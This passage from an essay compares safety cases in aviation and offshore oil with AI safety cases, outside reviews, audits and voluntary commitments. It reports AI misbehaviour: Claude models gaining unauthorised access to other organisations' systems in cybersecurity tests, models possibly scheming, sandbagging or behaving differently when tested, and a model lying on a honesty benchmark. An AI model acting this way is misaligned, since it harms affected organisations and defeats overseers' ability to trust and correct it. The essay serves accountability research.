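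Boeing broke the law when it misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the company admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. As a result, according to prosecutors quoted by Courthouse News, the group's report left out MCAS, and so did the manuals and training materials for American airlines.

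Boeing had a partial defence. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), it said that it had told the FAA "multiple times" about the expanded role of MCAS, and that agency staff had watched the system in flight tests. Prosecutors accepted in the 2021 agreement that some Boeing employees had told one part of the FAA. But another team at Boeing misled the FAA office that made the decision about training. A company can't meet its duty to disclose by telling someone at the regulator if it misleads the officials who need the information.

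These Boeing employees may well have believed that the aircraft was safe and regarded extra training as an expensive formality. If so, the deceit at Boeing and the carelessness over the Nimrod both began with people who were too sure their aircraft was safe. But the Nimrod team mostly failed to check, while people at Boeing had specific information and kept it from officials who needed it.

### How the criminal case ended

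The crashes exposed the deception, which the certification process had missed. After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, although the agency's analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than China, the EU and Canada did. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS less powerful and had it use two sensors, according to Fortune (2024).

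In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the same day agreed to drop the charge if the company kept certain promises for three years. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, $500 million in compensation to the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. According to PubKGroup, their reasons included a finding that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

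A panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, just before the agreement's three-year term ended. In May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Two months later, the company agreed to plead guilty. The deal set out in the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) would have required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor. The judge rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of monitor.

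In May 2025 the government made an even weaker deal, agreeing not to prosecute Boeing in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Fortune (2025) notes that Boeing could now choose its own compliance consultant. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge agreed with some of the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because it had a signed confession. He still dismissed the case because the law did not let him overrule prosecutors who had acted in good faith.

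Families of the victims appealed and lost. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families properly and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The appeal formally ended in June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, that a new $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates was about to start paying.

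No court has convicted anyone of the deception. Boeing blamed two low-level employees. One of them, a technical pilot, argued at trial that he was a scapegoat for the company's culture, and the jury acquitted him. In its 2025 opinion, the court noted that the government had also blamed that culture in its case against Boeing. It is hard to convict one person of a lie that a whole organisation made convenient, and prosecutors were unwilling to take Boeing to trial.

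In 2021 Boeing paid a penalty of $243.6 million, the same amount it agreed it had gained from the offence. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. The 2025 deal doubled the total penalty, but this came after two crashes and a broken agreement. A company that avoids disaster is much less likely ever to pay such a fine.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

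Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and the resulting fire burst large gas pipelines connected to the platform. The disaster killed 167 people.

The government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. His 1990 report found that workers often did not properly follow the company's permit system, which was meant to stop them from using equipment under repair. Senior managers assumed the system worked because they heard of no problems. They had also received a warning about what a prolonged gas fire could do to the platform, but had considered such a fire very unlikely. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the explosion, but Cullen thought the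 inspection was too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

Cullen's findings describe a failure to look for problems rather than an attempt to deceive. They also suggest that detailed rules would not have been enough, since Piper Alpha operated under the older system of prescriptive regulations and certificates. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. One was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

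Regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit a safety case for each installation. In it, the operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and describe how it would manage safety day to day. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1995 to get their cases accepted. After that, it was illegal to operate without an accepted case. It was also an offence to depart from the procedures in an accepted case, which gave the duty to act on it some legal force.

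Besides reading the documents, inspectors could board installations, question workers, demand records and order an operator to stop dangerous work at once. Later rules added independent checks of the equipment that mattered most for safety. These powers proved necessary between 2004 and 2007, when inspectors visited nearly 100 offshore installations and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, even though the regulator had accepted the installations' safety cases. An operator can describe excellent maintenance in its safety case and then cut the maintenance budget, and officials may not find out until someone inspects the equipment.

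### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer who warns of confirmation bias in safety cases, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that a safety case should try to show that the system is unsafe. Designers, she argues, have already convinced themselves that their system is safe, so another argument for that conclusion adds little. Safety engineers are valuable because they start from the opposite assumption and look for ways the system could kill someone. The Nimrod safety case closely fits her account. The people who wrote it expected to find the aircraft safe, and they classified a lethal fire hazard in a way that fit that conclusion.

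Practitioners do not deny the bias, but they mainly reply that methods like Hawkins's, which include a search for counter-evidence and independent review, can correct it. They add that biased engineers exist under every system, and that a written argument at least shows a reviewer what to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases". *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, lists the qualities he wanted, such as being succinct, "home-grown" and light on documents. Risktec concluded that safety cases are worthless unless engineers and operators build safety into their work.

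The Boeing case supports one of the practitioners' points, that getting rid of safety cases would not remove the motive to see a product as safe. The FAA certified the MAX through a system built largely on compliance with rules, and Boeing's staff were still too confident and withheld important evidence. However, the proposed remedy, independent review, corrects bias only if the reviewers do the work and can refuse to sign. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the adviser did not read the reports.

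### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend them in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) but accept that evidence of their effectiveness is thin. The most thorough attempt to collect it is probably *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill wrote for NASA ("assurance case" is a broader term that includes safety cases). They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners and listed the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Much of the support came from professional experience and plausible reasoning rather than measured accident rates. Practitioners' opinions are worth something, but people who write safety cases for a living are not neutral about whether they work.

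Britain began requiring offshore safety cases at a known date, so accidents before and after can be compared. But even if accidents fell, it would be hard to know how much safety cases contributed, because Britain also changed the regulator, strengthened inspection and required new emergency valves on pipelines at around the same time.

Disasters are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is then about 61%, compared with about 37% if safety cases do nothing, so a disaster-free 20 years would be only weak evidence that they work. Researchers could learn more from frequent events such as gas leaks and failed valve tests, although a company that reports its own leaks has some control over that record too.

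The argument for safety cases rests mainly on the reasoning behind them and the judgement of people who have used them. That is enough to justify trying them with AI, but not approving a dangerous model just because its developer has written one.

### What does not carry over to AI

Engineers understood fuel, hot pipes and sensors well enough for an investigator to say what a competent search would have found, so Haddon-Cave could call the loss of XV230 avoidable. AI researchers understand far less about how a model might cause a catastrophe, and they have no reliable failure rates to compare with a limit such as one in 100,000. More of their mistakes will therefore be honest. It will also be harder to expose a developer that didn't look for hazards, because it can plausibly say that nobody knew what to look for.

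Aviation and offshore regulators also had more power than those overseeing AI. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, and it later grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The Health and Safety Executive could reject a safety case and stop work on a platform. None of the main AI arrangements requires such approval. Officials also need the facts to use this power well, as the 737 MAX shows, but without the power even a well-informed regulator cannot stop a release.

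The failures in these three histories came to light because they ended in disaster. After an air crash, investigators can work backwards from the wreckage and flight recordings. But if a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack, police may never learn which model helped, let alone whether its developer dropped an inconvenient test. The histories also cannot show how common bad faith is, because careless or dishonest safety work that harmed nobody mostly stays hidden, as do the accidents that good safety cases prevented.

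AI reviewers can run thousands of dangerous scenarios on a copy of a model without risking a test pilot's life, and a second team can repeat the work within days. To have this advantage, they need access to the same model that the public will use, and it must behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, unlike Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently in emissions tests.

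## How far outside checks can replace trust

A reviewer who does not want to rely on the developer's word can check the logic of a safety case, repeat the tests, and look for evidence the developer left out. Checking the logic requires little more than the document. Repeating the tests requires access to the model in the form people will use. Finding omissions requires access to the company's records and some reason to believe they are complete. Outsiders attempted all three in 2026 and got furthest with the logic.

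Repeating tests can undo much of the damage from selective reporting. In the earlier worked example, a developer ran five versions of a test and reported only a pass, which left a 9.3% chance that the system was unsafe. If a reviewer then runs one new version, just as accurate and independent of the others, about 8 of the 82 unsafe systems would pass it, along with 760 of the 800 safe ones. The chance that a passing system is unsafe would fall to about 1.1%. Even if the developer had tried twenty versions, a pass on the reviewer's test would lower the chance from 18% to 2.3%. The reviewer doesn't need to know how many tests the developer ran. But the calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the reviewer's version has the same flaw as the others.

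Omissions are harder to detect. If a company has records of 200 test runs, four of which would invalidate its safety case, a reviewer who reads 20 records at random has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one of the four, and would have to read 105 for a 95% chance. That is tedious but feasible, especially if an AI system does the reading. But if the company leaves those four runs out of the records it hands over, sampling can't find them. The reviewer would need to compare the records with something the company didn't prepare for the review, such as its computing logs.

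A company can also hand over an incomplete list by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company found the fourth incident before METR had examined the material, but only because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

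That search covered 481 million transcripts, too many for any outside team to read. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, but an outside reviewer who did the same would be relying on Anthropic's model to check Anthropic's models. Using another company's model would reduce that problem, if Anthropic gave it access to the transcripts.

### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

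In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used methods from safety engineering to test that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

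DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm in secret, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, based on the model's poor results on tests that DeepMind had designed. If both abilities are necessary, a model that lacks either one could not cause severe harm in secret.

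The reviewers' first problem was that the safety case did not define "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. To continue their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without a definition, nobody could prove the claim wrong, because after an accident that killed 80 people, for example, the company could reply that it had meant something larger.

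The safety case was also vague about its setting. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people depend on. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when it decided to deploy the model or had only written it as research. Such gaps are normal in an exploratory paper but would be alarming if DeepMind had relied on the case to approve a launch. Outsiders also cannot judge whether DeepMind met the duty to act on the outcome, because they do not know which decision, if any, depended on it.

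The reviewers then disputed the premise about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers gave two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

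Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so their argument depends mostly on CrowdStrike. Both events were accidents, which strengthens the reviewers' case, though a defender of DeepMind could raise it as an objection. In each, one bad change got past ordinary controls and did enormous damage without anyone trying to hide it, so a model with the same access and worse intentions might not need much stealth. DeepMind had described its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with human employees.

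For this, the reviewers needed only a careful reading of the document and knowledge of two well-known accidents, not DeepMind's trust or cooperation. They could establish less about the evidence. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm in real use. They also found no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

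The reviewers also lacked engineering documents. In older industries, a safety case draws on separate records in which engineers identify hazards, estimate the risks and work out what the system must do to be safe. DeepMind published none of these with its paper, and the reviewers did not know whether any existed. They could not have told a company that never did the work from one that did it but kept it private.

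The review therefore provides little evidence about DeepMind's good faith. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field and do not single out DeepMind. That seems fair, since the AI Security Institute's researchers also thought that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Either an honest team with immature methods or a team that had avoided awkward questions could easily have produced this document, and the reviewers had no unpublished results to help them tell which. DeepMind did a few things that a company with something to hide would be less likely to do, such as listing several objections to its own argument and releasing its tests for others to run. But it did not explain why the risks behind those objections were acceptable.

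The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card and too late to affect the release. It could have been faster, because the reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind could have provided, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it might cause harm. They write that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

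Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by AI agents at the company Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions about risk themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. This would avoid spending months on the exact meaning of a company's claim, but it would require far more access than Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had.

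### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has had some of that access and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including the second, a 186-page report published in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with something close to a safety case, made up of eight claims. These include that the company's models probably cannot do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining scenarios.

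METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public did not see. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

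Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These judgements are compatible because, if a model can't cause a catastrophe, a reviewer can call the risk low without knowing what the model would do if it could.

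The inability argument requires less trust than any other part of Anthropic's case, because outsiders can measure a model's abilities for themselves. METR often does this, although it ran no new tests for this review. But the argument fails once models become capable enough. As models improve, Anthropic will have to rely more on the claim that training has produced good behaviour. Outsiders find this hardest to check, because they need to know how the company trained the model and what its staff noticed along the way.

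METR's spring review of a section of Anthropic's February report, on the danger of models automating research, was similarly mixed. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative answer, a small mistake that mattered more because the survey was small. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

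Access to private material also revealed differences between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its model monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another difference. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

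The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie. But good faith also means expressing about as much confidence as one has, and the company sounded surer in public than in private. Outsiders could have noticed this only by reading both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

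The August report contains some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company admitted that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses other lapses that the company listed, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Companies that want only to look good do not usually volunteer such things. Still, a reader cannot infer from these admissions that the company has disclosed every lapse.

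METR's most thorough work on Anthropic is weak in a different way, because readers can see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence, much of which, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

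This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR gains less from a reassuring answer. But Cotra wants readers to be able to form their own view from the published evidence, and this falls short of that. She points out that such openness would also let outsiders judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

### Access, money and the fear of bad publicity

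Outside reviewers usually need the developer's permission to get access. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concedes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information without the public finding out, so readers cannot know whether another company did.

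METR also says that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although customers and legislators would probably have wanted them.

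The terms varied a good deal over the year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March | Their best internal models and a wide range of private information | Withdraw silently or redact private information, but not block the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
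| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact private information (it redacted a lot), while METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic offered broader access in mid-October, too late for the misalignment review, which METR had taken on under older terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The arrangement comes close to Ryan Greenblatt's proposal for an independent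 team inside the company. It should help most with omissions, since people who work in the building may hear about a strange result that nobody would have thought to put in a report.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared such teams to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) finds the comparison absurd, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the job.

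Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR cannot delay a release. METR's work can still be useful without that authority. It published an unflattering review in October even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, and in November it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. A captured reviewer would probably have been gentler. But both cases were public, and METR's account of the pilot suggests that relationships have more influence over small decisions made out of public view.

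Financial ties create a similar problem. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also works with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and such a firm may hope to sell other services to the companies it examines. The Boeing employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf were in a similar position, and many of those surveyed reported undue pressure. Even without a bribe, auditors can be biased by knowing that harsh auditors don't get hired again. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer a fee, though it would then have to know which auditors were good.

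Few people are qualified to do outside reviews, and they move between employers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing California's AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had gone to work for Anthropic, another for OpenAI, and a third for California's emergency services agency. There is nothing improper about these moves, but a reviewer who may apply for a job at the company next year has a reason to soften criticism of it. A strict ban on such moves might leave very few people able to do the reviews.

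Criticism can also discourage companies from publishing at all, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. After DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case, six people spent three months documenting its faults. A rival that published nothing avoided this scrutiny. The reviewers tried to limit the harm by being constructive and thanking DeepMind. They also recommend that companies with secret evidence at least say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. However, courtesy will not change the incentive much as long as publishing is optional. If every developer had to publish, companies could no longer avoid criticism by staying silent.

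### Audits, verifiers and a register

Illinois will become the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers when yearly compliance audits under SB 315 begin in 2028. Because the law requires these audits, a developer cannot quietly withdraw when it expects bad findings, as companies could in METR's pilot.

An audit is best suited to checking what the company did. An auditor could find out whether the company ran the tests its framework promised, and whether its procedures would record a failed run as reliably as a successful one. A serious auditor might also compare the list of test runs with the computing logs to look for omissions, which reviewers of published documents cannot detect. But a compliance audit does not necessarily settle whether the tests were good or whether the model is safe. The main faults that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues see in DeepMind's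 safety case, such as leaving the harm undefined and relying on a weak premise about stealth, would count as violations only if the law or the company's own framework had required something better.

A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by August the company was assessing Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. An auditor who visits once a year would often examine a model after its successor was already on sale. It may be more realistic to hope that the findings improve the company's practices before the next release.

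California has taken a different approach with two laws signed in 2026, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An SB 813 verifier could therefore assess whether a model is dangerous, a question an Illinois auditor may never reach.

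Both laws deal with the quality of reviewers more than with their access to developers. A register makes it easier to exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, and common standards give an honest auditor something to cite when a client asks for a softer report. As the governor's office describes them, however, neither law requires a developer to give a verifier access. The state's advisers proposed compulsory independent testing only in November, which strongly suggests that the two laws don't already provide it. Until such a requirement passes, a developer with a weak safety case can choose not to commission a review.

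Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support California's general approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. They also think the state needs to strengthen its network of evaluators. That may be harder than passing the laws. Reviewing one published safety case took six people with scientific and technical backgrounds about four person-months. A state that wanted a similar review before every major release would need many such teams.

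### Employees who know what is missing

People who saw the omitted evidence are best placed to reveal the omission. A tester knows how many runs there were, and an engineer may remember a warning that never reached the safety team. Either could quickly tell a regulator what an auditor might not find in a month. But they may keep quiet, as several Boeing employees did about the 737 MAX.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But SB 53's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a saleswoman who learns that the company plans to sell a version of the model that the safety case never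 covered probably does not, and neither does a contractor who ran some of the tests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The state's general whistleblower law protects other Californian employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime or a breach of regulations. It helps less when a document is misleading but lawful, and much of the bad faith in safety cases is likely to take that form. Whistleblower protection also doesn't help when employees see no problem. The engineers who left the Nimrod's hazards open for years seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe, so they had no reason to report them.

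Even a worried employee has to decide whether the law covers her concern. SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the act. Suppose a tester finds that a colleague dropped four bad runs from a safety case. She may not know whether the model is dangerous, because those runs would have helped her find out. If the company's framework never promised to report every run, she may not be able to point to a violation either.

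## Voluntary promises that companies can rewrite

Until recently, the only rules for frontier AI were the companies' own. Developers promised governments in 2023 and 2024 to test their models, and described in their safety frameworks when they would hold a model back. They mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept these promises, and they can change the promises.

### Breaking, narrowing and changing a promise

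Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50% on a test of some dangerous skill, and its new model scores 60%. The company could still release the model in several ways, some much more honest than others. It could ignore the promise and hope nobody remembers it. It could decide that the limit was only ever meant for chatbots and doesn't cover this model, which is for programmers. Or it could announce that it is raising the limit to 70% and explain why.

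A company can break a promise without acting in bad faith. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses under the first version of its safety framework. For example, the company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It published an honest account of these lapses and judged that they had posed minimal risk. A company that hides a broken promise also fails in its duty to disclose.

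Narrow readings are harder to judge, because promises can be ambiguous. It helps to ask whether the company would have read the promise the same way before it knew the result. It probably would have if it published the exception in advance. If the exception first appears alongside the failing score, the company most likely read the promise narrowly because it wanted to release the model.

A company that openly changes a promise meets the duty to disclose, and the change may be sensible if the old promise rested on a mistake. The company acts in bad faith if it never meant to keep the promise or gives reasons for the change that it doesn't believe, though outsiders can rarely prove either. Even an honest change hurts people who relied on the old promise, such as an engineer who took a job because of it or a legislator who decided no law was needed. A company can therefore act in good faith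 throughout and still make promises that nobody should rely on.

### The White House and Seoul promises

Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its flaws), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

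Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Indicators met |
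|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Palantir | 47% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Scale AI | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. (The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but the higher scores in its detailed table match this average.) Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 23%. The abstract gives 17%, which is the average if Palantir gets no marks instead of full marks. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every area they had promised to cover.

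These scores measure only what companies published. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, yet a company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. Other scores are probably too generous. Half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, so they automatically met most of the indicators on labelling such content. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

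A company could also argue that it had promised very little. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the leading ones of the time, such as GPT-4, so a signatory that never built such a model was arguably free to do nothing. The study cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because it does not compare signatories with other companies or with their own conduct before 2023. The earliest signatories scored highest, but they may already have worked this way before signing.

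The promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit is easier to check because it required one document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit in February 2025.

| First framework published | Original Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024, just before the summit | Google |
| Summer 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft only) |
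| Apparently none by the deadline | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the 16 original signatories kept the promise in full, including three that had published their frameworks before making it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a more complete version in August 2025, six months late.

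Five companies published a framework in the month it was due, so the deadline probably did some good. But writing a policy document is easier than delaying a model. Gallagher cites the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that their effectiveness was still uncertain.

### Narrow readings at xAI and Google

xAI's August 2025 framework had an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

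This defence has some merit, since a coding tool mostly writes code rather than answering questions about the world. But xAI almost certainly knew when it published the framework that it was about to release a coding model, and it could have added a one-sentence exception. Gallagher also argues that the danger the limit is meant to address, losing control of a model, is if anything greater with models that act on their own. A coding model that lies about what it has changed in a program could do real damage.

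xAI did disclose the score, but it then neglected its duty to act on the result. The late exception looks like bad faith, though it could also be carelessness if one team wrote the framework and another approved the release.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 points, so passing by a single point means little. The limit is also lax, because a model that lied on 499 of those questions would satisfy it.

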